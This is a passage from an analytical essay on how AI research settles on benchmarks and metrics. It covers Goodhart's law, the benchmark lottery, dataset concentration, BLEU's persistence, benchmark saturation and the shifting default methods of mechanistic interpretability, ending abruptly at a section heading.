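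By Donoho's account, AI research is close to the fully connected case, since good ideas spread almost at once. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reran models of this type with other settings and found that less contact helped only in a narrow range of cases, in which learning is especially difficult, so the models don't show that AI researchers should generally talk less. AI may sometimes be in that range, because differences between methods are often small compared with the noise in their scores, but nobody has measured how often. Zollman's later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that there is no simple relationship between how connected people are and how accurate their beliefs become.

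The review also describes *information cascades*, in which people see what others do but not their reasons. For example, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three, then announces a guess that everyone later in line can hear. You are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the first three people have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out your own draw, and the second person's guess tips the evidence slightly towards red. So you say "red" as well, and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles drawn were blue. In laboratory experiments, groups largely behave as the model predicts, although individuals sometimes trust their own draw, which helps those behind them.

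A researcher who adopts a measure because well-known laboratories use it is in a similar position. If the later laboratories were mostly following the earlier ones, the tenth to adopt the measure adds much less evidence of its quality than the first. Researchers can break a cascade by publishing their reasons and their own tests of the measure, which the people in the marble game cannot do.

Donoho thinks that a single early result can steer a field. He argues that other designs, cheaper to run and easier to explain, could have matched AlexNet's score in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and that if somebody had entered one, investment might have gone to that design instead. The claim about matching scores rests on later technical work, but the claim about investment is speculation. His argument concerns which method benefited from the contest, and he expects that progress would have been similar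 with another winner.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Zollman's medical researchers learn from real outcomes, whereas AI researchers usually learn from a benchmark score, which is a proxy for what they want to know. The best-known warning about relying on proxies is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Campolo gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

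Part of the problem arises even if nobody cheats. Suppose a field tries 20 methods and keeps the one with the highest score. Each method has a true quality and a score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A correlation of 1 means the score matches quality exactly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. A method with score s has an expected true quality of r × s. The highest of 20 random scores averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected true quality is r × 1.87.

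| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner's average score** | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| **Winner's average true quality** | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| **Chance that the winner is worse than the average method** | under 1% | about 28% |

The leaderboard looks the same in both columns, so researchers who saw only the scores couldn't tell which situation they were in. With the weaker proxy, they would overestimate the field's progress more than threefold.

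Trying more methods doesn't help much. With 1,000 candidates the best score averages 3.24, and with r = 0.3 the winner's expected quality rises only to 0.97. Still, in this model, choosing by a weak proxy always gives a higher expected quality than choosing at random, which gives 0. That is a good reason to use an imperfect measure when there is no better one.

In the more serious version of Goodhart's law, people change their behaviour because of the measure. A laboratory that trains its model on questions resembling those in the test can raise the score without improving much else, and the correlation between score and quality then falls. If this correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.3 after a field adopted a test, the quality of the winner would drop by two-thirds, and no one could tell from the scores.

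Reusing a test creates a related statistical problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that for a score to reliably estimate performance on new data from the same source, the test data must, among other things, be independent of the models. Researchers weaken that independence when they use the last test score to choose their next experiment. The estimate may still be valid, but its margin of error can be much wider. In remarks that Gelman (2024) reprinted in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman similarly found it hard to tell how much of machine learning's apparent success came from fitting the standard benchmarks.

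How much a measure degrades once it becomes a target varies by test. After years of competition on ImageNet, models ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt test set as on the original, so a popular target can remain a good way to compare methods. Goodhart's law is a reason to check whether a measure still works, but it doesn't show that the measure has failed.

### The benchmark lottery

The calculation above takes the proxy as given, although someone had to choose it. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method needs luck as well as merit to succeed, because it has to suit the tasks that the community happens to accept. They call this the *benchmark lottery*.

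"The Benchmark Lottery" tested whether the choice of tasks changes which model ranks first on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks whose scores researchers average into one. It used the results of 55 models to recalculate the ranking for different selections of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. When the comparison covered the order of the top three or top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings were different. Many of the models were variants of the transformer, so some of them probably scored closely enough for chance to reorder them too. Still, which model ranks first may depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers pick.

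Averaging also favours models that perform evenly across tasks. Suppose one model scores 95, 95 and 40 on three tasks and another scores 78 on each. The second has the higher average, 78 against 76.7, but anyone who needs only the first two tasks should choose the first. Older methods also have an advantage, because researchers have had longer to add tricks that suit the benchmark.

Dehghani and colleagues found another problem in fields where researchers choose their own tests. In recommender systems, which suggest products or films, and in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers had more freedom over tasks and evaluation rules. They could therefore fit the test to their method, which the paper calls "rigging the lottery". Researchers cannot change a fixed set of tasks to favour their own method, though the set may be arbitrary.

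### Ideas that become useful later

Lotfi and colleagues focus on methods that lose the competition and disappear. They borrow the biological term *exaptation*, for when a trait evolves for one purpose and later becomes important for another. Bones that formed part of the jaw in the ancestors of mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. An example in AI is the U-Net, a neural network designed in 2015 to outline structures in medical images, which later became the core of programs that generate pictures.

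An idea can be put to a new use only if it survives until somebody finds that use. The mathematical core of *backpropagation*, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a neural network during training, appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, written in Finnish. Backpropagation became popular in machine learning only in 1986. Suppose an unfashionable idea has a 95% chance each year of keeping at least one active researcher. Its chance of lasting 16 years is 44%, but falls to 7% if the yearly chance is 85%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small extra pressure against unfashionable work adds up over time. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a dominant benchmark culture applies this pressure, because work that doesn't raise a score struggles to get published or funded. They call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax".

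It is hard to say how large the tax is. All the examples Lotfi and colleagues give are ideas that survived. Ideas that nobody pursued leave little trace, and they concede that they can't point to one. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a forgotten idea, unlike an extinct species, may still be in a library or occur to someone again. Related forms of backpropagation, for example, appeared in control theory in 1960 and in a 1974 thesis by Paul Werbos, who was trying to model political forecasting.

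Another of their examples partly undercuts their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to spot the fakes, did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Reviewers could evidently still see value in an idea without a top score two years after AlexNet.

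### Does safety have an answer key?

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks served AI well while the field was asking whether machines could behave intelligently. They argue that the field now asks whether machines can do so while also being aligned with human values, interpretable and safe. The ground truth doesn't depend on the evaluator when the task is to spot a bird in a photograph or to play Go, whose rules are fixed before the game starts. Lotfi and colleagues say safety and interpretability have no such ground truth, because people have to decide through discussion what the words should mean.

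They cite disagreement among specialists as evidence. Philosophers and computer scientists have several conflicting definitions of alignment, and specialists haven't agreed on what makes a system interpretable. In fairness research, a mathematical result shows that some reasonable criteria can't all hold at once. They argue that when a field adopts a benchmark before resolving such questions, it makes progress towards "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first".

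The contrast between capability and safety is less sharp than they suggest. Claims about capability also use vague terms. An answer key can show that a model solved a problem, but not that it "reasons". And many questions about safety have factual answers, such as whether a model gives working instructions for making a poison, or whether a particular internal computation causes a particular output. People do have to settle by discussion how much risk is acceptable, or how complete an explanation needs to be.

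Their second argument doesn't depend on this contrast. Decades of use have given researchers some confidence that better scores on capability benchmarks go with better systems, but nobody has comparable experience with safety measures. In the earlier calculation, r for a safety measure might be 0.9 or 0.3, and the field could be selecting strongly on that measure before anyone knows which.

One argument for more measurement in safety research is that developers were able to improve methods for training models on human feedback because they could evaluate the results. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field should develop safety metrics, but they object to using them as the main way to choose between research projects before anyone has checked that the metrics track the goal.

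### Several standards at once

Their main remedy is to judge research in several ways. A conference could score papers once for benchmark results and once for originality, then accept the best from each list, so that a promising idea with mediocre benchmark results would still get published. It could choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a paper deserves a closer look. They point to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which judges submissions on correctness and significance and does not require novelty or benchmark gains.

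They also want funders to support exploratory work for a limited time and then review the results, and conferences to set aside space for research that criticises the benchmarks. They admit that some of the protected work will fail and that nobody can tell in advance which. They think being wrong about all this would lead only to "some inefficiency", whereas ignoring it could mean missing what the field most needs. This may underrate the inefficiency. If AI systems are improving quickly, delay in safety research is harmful, and Zollman's simulations suggest that keeping alternatives alive does slow a community down.

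More basically, having several standards makes it harder to compare work. If every group can choose the standard it is judged by, a field may end up where AI was before 1987, with rival schools and no way to decide between them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that they want several kinds of evaluation rather than none, and that each piece of work would still have to do well by some criterion.

Using several measures doesn't have to mean giving up a ranking. Suppose k measures each have correlation r with true quality and their errors are independent. The correlation of their average with true quality is

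r / √( r² + (1 − r²) / k )

With five measures and r = 0.3, this gives 0.58. The best of 20 methods would then have an expected true quality of about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.56 expected with one measure. The gain shrinks if the measures share a flaw, for example if the same language model grades all of them. Someone also still has to choose which measures to average, which brings back the benchmark lottery.

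A conference can avoid that choice by keeping the lists separate, because it accepts hundreds of papers. This is harder for a company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, because each must reach a single answer. Lotfi and colleagues note that benchmarks are already starting to appear in AI regulation, and warn that legal standards are far harder to revise than researchers' habits.

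## Counts of papers and surveys of researchers

Formal models can show how a field might settle on a few measures. To find out how far AI has done so, researchers have counted the datasets and metrics in published papers. Counts don't show why people chose those measures, so a few researchers have also asked them.

### A few datasets do most of the work

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) was the first such count for machine learning as a whole. Its data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results that volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers maintained. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

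They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = (average difference in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use of a dataset)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose the papers on a task use five datasets 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The average use is 20, and the average difference over the ten possible pairs is 25. The coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average use, or 0.625. The median task in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. They found a smaller rise in language tasks, and none in some versions of their analysis.

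Many of the popular datasets came from somewhere else. The table gives the figures for the median task.

| | Papers using a dataset made for another task | Datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| **All tasks** | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| **Computer vision** | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| **Language** | 27.4% | 76.0% |

So researchers usually made more datasets for their own task than they borrowed from other tasks, but used the borrowed ones more. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset made for that purpose. Many used ImageNet, but photographs that are good for testing object recognition may be poor for testing image generation. Borrowing can be reasonable, though, and the figures don't distinguish researchers who added new labels to an old dataset from those who used it unchanged.

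The popular datasets also came from few institutions. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it, and found that datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. They had to leave out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets, because a database of authors did not list the dissertation that introduced them. Including them would reduce the number of institutions to seven.

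Large datasets are expensive to make, and some require data that few organisations have, so part of this concentration is unavoidable. The concentration still gives those organisations influence over what everyone else works on. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight most used datasets. The makers of one of these, MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew it after a privacy controversy.

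Most new benchmarks never become standards. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the same catalogue, only 51% of which had results from three or more different dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%.

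Some benchmarks may look abandoned, or less used than they were, because results are missing from the Papers With Code catalogue. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 benchmark datasets and found 14 that reported a new record. From those 14, they estimated that the catalogue included about a third of all records, though the small number of papers makes this a rough estimate.

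They also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones came with a public leaderboard. Ten of the popular datasets and four of the unpopular ones had a first or last author from a leading university or company. Being part of a competition made no difference. An institution's fame could attract users, or famous institutions could make better datasets, and a comparison of 40 datasets can't separate these explanations.

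Both studies are now history. Their data end in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, when researchers commonly trained a separate model for each task.

### Who makes the tests for language models

Cebrian and colleagues made a more recent count, covering large language models and similar systems. They collected data on 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025 and on 248 benchmarks that a public registry listed in June 2025, and they also simulated how people choose benchmarks. They conclude that many more organisations now build models, while influence over benchmarks remains concentrated.

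To measure that influence, they gave each benchmark an authority score:

authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

Stars are bookmarks that users leave on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The logarithm keeps a few enormously popular benchmarks from swamping the rest. The paper doesn't give its base, but a different base would multiply every score by the same number and leave comparisons unchanged. Here are two invented benchmarks, using natural logarithms:

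| | Citations | Stars | From citations | From stars | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark P** | 3,000 | 1,000 | 8.01 | 1.73 | 9.73 |
| **Benchmark Q** | 300 | 10,000 | 5.71 | 2.30 | 8.01 |

P has ten times as many citations as Q but only 22% more authority. The next step is to divide each benchmark's score equally among the institutions whose researchers made it. If four institutions made P and one made Q, each of the four gets 2.4 points and the institution that made Q gets 8.0.

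An institution's total is the sum of its shares. An institution that made ten benchmarks with ten citations each and no stars would score 24 points, while one that made a single benchmark with 10,000 citations would score 9.2. The measure therefore rewards making many benchmarks more than making one that everybody uses, although making a widely used benchmark is closer to what people usually mean by setting a standard.

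By this measure, the top institution held 31% of all authority and the top three held 49%. By comparison, the largest producer of models made about 17% of them. The Gini coefficient for authority across 424 institutions was 0.89. Authors in the United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks. In a related count of links between benchmarks, authors and institutions, Google came first, followed by Microsoft and Stanford University.

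These figures can't all be right. The paper also reports a concentration index of 0.042 for institutions, calculated as the sum of their squared shares, but a single institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.31², or 0.096, by itself. A table of robustness checks gives the Gini coefficient as 0.675 before any adjustment, and a chart of benchmarks by country shows 0.889, so the headline figure of 0.89 may describe countries. A coefficient of 0.675 would still mean that influence was very unevenly spread.

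The data on institutions are also shaky. Cebrian and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paper's title and year and asked it for each author's institution and country. They did not match its answers to a standard list of institutions. The results would exaggerate concentration if the model guessed a famous university whenever it couldn't identify an author's institution, and understate concentration if it spelled one university's name in two ways. The analysis also treats all unknown affiliations as one institution, which ranks seventh in the count of links.

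The contrast between models and benchmarks mostly disappears when they are grouped by country. Nearly nine in ten of the models whose makers had a known location came from the same three countries.

Citations and stars measure attention, which isn't quite the same as use. Of the 20 benchmarks with the most authority, only MMLU, GSM8K and MATH were among the core tests in HELM, a well-known collection of evaluations. The registry also leaves out tests whose data or code are private. The safest conclusion is that a small number of mostly American institutions make a large share of the public benchmarks that attract attention. Koch and colleagues had found much the same with different data.

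### BLEU, a metric that outlasted better ones

Relying on one measure is easier to defend if nothing better exists. Machine translation researchers kept relying on one for years after better measures had appeared.

BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a machine's translation by comparing it with a human one. It counts how many of the machine's words and sequences of up to four words also appear in the human version, and it penalises translations that are too short. If the human translator wrote "the cat sat on the mat", a machine that writes "the cat lay on the mat" matches five of six words and three of five word pairs. A machine that writes "a cat was sitting on the rug" matches only three of seven words and one of six pairs, although its meaning is arguably closer. Unlike human judges, BLEU is fast, nearly free and gives the same score whenever it is run in the same way.

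Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human judges. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Meanwhile, researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics, which generally agreed better with human judgement than BLEU did. At the conferences in the study, 89% of these metrics never appeared in any translation paper other than the one that introduced them.

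Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers used BLEU because they wanted to compare their results with earlier work and felt they knew what a difference of one BLEU point meant. Peer review may have added pressure. In 2017 a reviewer for a major conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, without BLEU. This looks like a case of increasing returns, since BLEU was useful largely because everyone else used it.

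The scores were often not comparable. Nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier papers instead of running the older systems again. But a BLEU score depends on details such as how the software splits text into words and whether it ignores capital letters. Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese-to-English translations from one system after preparing the text in different ways, and got scores from 25.5 to 27.8. The top two systems in the contest that the translations came from were only 1.1 BLEU points apart.

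The choice of metric could also change the winner. In that contest, the NiuTrans system had the highest BLEU score, but another system narrowly beat it on chrF, which compares sequences of letters instead of words. Human judges also ranked that other system first. Marie and colleagues still consider BLEU valid when used properly, but they object to researchers relying on it alone, usually without any statistical test.

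A later count suggests that researchers were slow to change their habits. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024) looked at 345 papers from 2020 to 2023. Nearly all used BLEU, which was one of the search terms, but only 10.4% used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings.

There is good reason to keep metrics like BLEU for languages with little data, since counting matching words or letters requires only a human translation to compare with. Cavalin and colleagues point out that most progress with neural metrics has been in about a hundred languages, while almost 7,000 others lack enough data even to train a translation system.

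The field's main annual contest, WMT, has long relied on human judges. In 2025, annotators for most languages marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0% to 100% (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For two language pairs, the score came from the errors themselves, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one.

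The organisers also used these ratings as the ground truth for testing automatic metrics, and included BLEU only as a baseline. Large language models were best at identifying which of two systems was better overall. On individual passages, simpler methods that compare the output with a human translation, including chrF, did better than language models and specially trained metrics. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

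Automatic scores still provide a ranking before the human results arrive. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combined several trained metrics with the verdicts of two language models, partly because developers may already have tuned their systems to score well on one of these measures. The human results then replaced that ranking. WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for its latest translation contest. The organisers have tested automatic metrics against human ratings since 2008, so researchers could see how BLEU compared with other metrics throughout the 2010s, when most papers reported only BLEU. The counts of ordinary papers stop in 2023, so they can't show how many researchers have since moved to other metrics.

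### How many benchmarks still separate the best models

Even a good benchmark can become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for saturation. They started with the 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and considered those that appeared in at least five reports. They then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as tests in several languages.

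For each benchmark, they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap between them by an estimate of its standard error. With n questions in the test, the calculation is

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or above. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

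This formula for the standard error divides by √n, whereas the usual one divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues made the change so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results, but it has a large effect. If the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 86%, dividing by √500 is equivalent to having about 22 questions and gives an index of 0.84, which counts as high. Dividing by 500 would give an index of 0.02, which counts as low. A paired analysis could detect still smaller differences.

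When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five ranging from very low to very high. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their study is therefore more useful for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. If the five best models all got about 30% on a very hard test, the index would be high, although the models would still be failing most of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to tell from saturation. Stagnation can end suddenly. When Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 records of best scores over time by shape, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

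Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when the test is larger. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on privacy alone. Saturation isn't necessarily bad. If a test is valid and every leading model gets nearly full marks, the models can do the task, and researchers can move on to a harder one.

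### Why people say they choose a method

Researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour have many methods to choose from and no agreed way to rank them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, studied both what these researchers publish and how people pick a method. Explainability is broader than mechanistic interpretability and includes any technique meant to help people understand why a model produced an output.

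One survey used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% tested explanations on real users. In 56% of the papers, the researchers said they had checked *faithfulness*, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model being explained does.

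Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors at this rate would have little effect on the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they make the two figures of 11% less reliable, because an error rate of 12% is as large as the figures themselves. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at every conference, so random error is unlikely to have produced it, but the model could have made the same kind of mistake each time.

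In the same data, mechanistic interpretability's share of explainability papers rose from one year to the next at all three conferences: from 8% to 17% at ICML, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people about a recent project in which they had used an explainability method. About 71% of the 34 people in the main results were academics. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing their method. Eighteen (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said it had rigorous research behind it.

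The survey is too small to rank the reasons with confidence. The 34 people were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the true figure for popularity could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, and for rigorous backing from about 14% to 45%. People may also be reluctant to admit that they followed the crowd, so the survey may understate popularity. The answers do show that a good number of researchers will openly give popularity as a reason. That reason has some merit, because a widely used method has had more chances to fail in public, but it can feed an information cascade.

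Other answers suggest that people might choose a method for its popularity because they can't test it. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

*Feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, was the most common approach, but its popularity had not produced a single standard. The 24 people who had used it named 16 different techniques. Only four people had used mechanistic interpretability. But feature attribution was the main subject of only 18% of the conference papers, about the same share as mechanistic interpretability. The methods that are most common in new research may therefore differ from those that people use in their projects.

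About three-quarters of the 34 respondents said that explainability methods helped them at least moderately. People who found the methods useless may have been less likely to answer. Users can also be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong.

### What language researchers make of interpretability

For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) ran a larger survey on whether interpretability research influences other work. Of the 138 people in natural language processing who responded, 61% did not work on interpretability. The researchers defined interpretability research broadly, as any research that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally.

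Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better or because outsiders read only the best papers.

Mosbach and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, and people who thought the subject pointless had little reason to reply. The share who called it important, 96%, is therefore probably higher than it would be across the whole field. The difference between insiders and outsiders is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions and one might have expected insiders to be more enthusiastic.

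The study also traced citations among 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at two major language conferences between 2018 and 2023. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. More of the citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield than from within it, although a program assigned the subjects of most of the citing papers and made some errors.

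A paper can be cited without changing what people do, and most citations to the leading interpretability papers only gave background. Semantic Scholar, the database behind the study, also flags citations that seem to have strongly influenced the citing paper. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 had no flagged citation to any interpretability paper. But among the less famous outside papers that did have a flagged citation to a leading interpretability paper, more than a third proposed new methods. Interpretability seems to have influenced a good deal of ordinary research but less of the most cited work.

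Mosbach and colleagues also asked people in and around the field what was missing from it. A quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a big picture or a unified understanding, and 10% mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods are reliable, which leaves it unclear how to judge the work. Critics of benchmark culture have the opposite worry, that a field will commit to a few measures too early. Mosbach and colleagues recommend that researchers develop standard, robust methods.

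The starting set for the citation data leaves out the main machine learning conferences, online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and the web pages where companies such as Anthropic publish their research. This gap affects mechanistic interpretability in particular, because much of the work on it first appeared in those places.

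## A case history: the methods that set the agenda in interpretability

The default method in mechanistic interpretability changed several times over about ten years. Most of the field's forum posts and company web pages are still online, and in some of them researchers explain why they adopted or abandoned a method. These explanations give some idea of what caused each change.

### Saliency maps and probes

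In the 2010s, interpretability researchers in machine learning mostly studied image classifiers. Their usual tool was the *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. In a simple version, a program calculates how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, then marks the pixels with the largest effect. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same map, which meant those maps couldn't show what the network had learned. By 2020, many researchers distrusted saliency maps.

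Researchers who studied language models sometimes borrowed saliency maps but relied more on other methods, including probes. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this work back to 2016. A typical study tested whether a network's activations contained information about grammar. Critics soon found that many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes, and they continued to use the method.

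The language researchers had a popular workshop from 2018 and their own track at a major conference from 2020, but the rest of machine learning paid them little attention. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, papers that cited the main computer vision conference outnumbered those that cited any of the main language conferences by more than three to one.

### Circuits and a new name

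Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published a series of articles called Circuits in the online journal Distill. They tried to work out what individual neurons in an image classifier did and how the connections between them produced the result. A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that together do a particular job. In one example, a neuron that responded to cars got its input from neurons that responded to wheels, windows and car bodies.

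Chris Olah, who led this work, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps. After he and others moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models, and in 2021 they defined the aim as reverse engineering. In 2022 they described *induction heads*, parts of a model that help it continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", an induction head finds what came after an earlier A, which helps the model predict B.

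The Circuits articles offered a framing and some examples that anyone could inspect, but no benchmark. Olah's group published them when the usual method in computer vision was losing credibility.

Language researchers already had these aims and most of these methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers differed from the existing researchers mainly in culture. Many newcomers entered the field from outside machine learning because they feared that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, neither community saw much of the other's work.

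As a result, people credited ideas to the wrong source. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's interpretability team, credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two other groups had used it in 2020. He classified the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but did not classify the paper that way. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked on Twitter about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

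Even so, many researchers in the older community started calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this mostly by incentives. Students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, charities had given millions of dollars in grants for it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. Using the term also signalled that a researcher was following the newer community's work. By 2024 some people used "mechanistic" only for explanations of cause and effect inside a network, while others used it for any study of a network's internals, for whatever the newer community produced, or for all interpretability research.

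Researchers could adopt the name without changing their methods, so technical merit can't explain why it spread. Its spread is the clearest sign in this history that money and attention influenced the field. But Saphra and Wiegreffe belonged to the older community, and their evidence is public remarks and lists of grants rather than a survey. They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

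### How sparse autoencoders became the default

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to address this problem. In October 2023 Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity", which used an SAE to find interpretable features in a one-layer language model. It was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. In May 2024 Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some responded to the same idea in several languages and in images.

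Others followed quickly. In June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied SAEs to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to "Towards Monosemanticity" from 2024 alone.

The appeal came partly from the findings and partly from a public demonstration. Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and for a short time anyone could chat with the altered model, which mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers this the moment when the field committed to SAEs. He points out that Anthropic didn't compare the method with simpler ones, such as telling the model to talk about the bridge.

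SAEs also came with a definition of success, which was accurate reconstruction from few active features. If an old design explained 80% of the variance with 50 active features and a new one explained 85% with the same number, the new one counted as better. Researchers could improve this number without agreeing on what the network's real features were, and they soon produced several new designs. They also tried other measures. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024) proposed a way to test how interpretable the features themselves were.

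Free tools mattered because training SAEs is expensive. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope with more than a fifth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Potts estimates that repeating the training would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. With Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features, a student could start work the same day. This is a good example of what Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility.

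Newcomers often learned the methods from people already using them. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety, became a main way into the field, and DeepMind's team supervised some of its projects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) also advertised jobs in the field, which it described as small but growing quickly.

Potts often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. In August 2024 he warned on Twitter that the field was converging too early on SAEs, which had no record of practical success. He had a stake in the debate, since he works on a rival family of methods and helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. Someone else had already tried to define practical success.

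### Ten predictions about the May 2024 release

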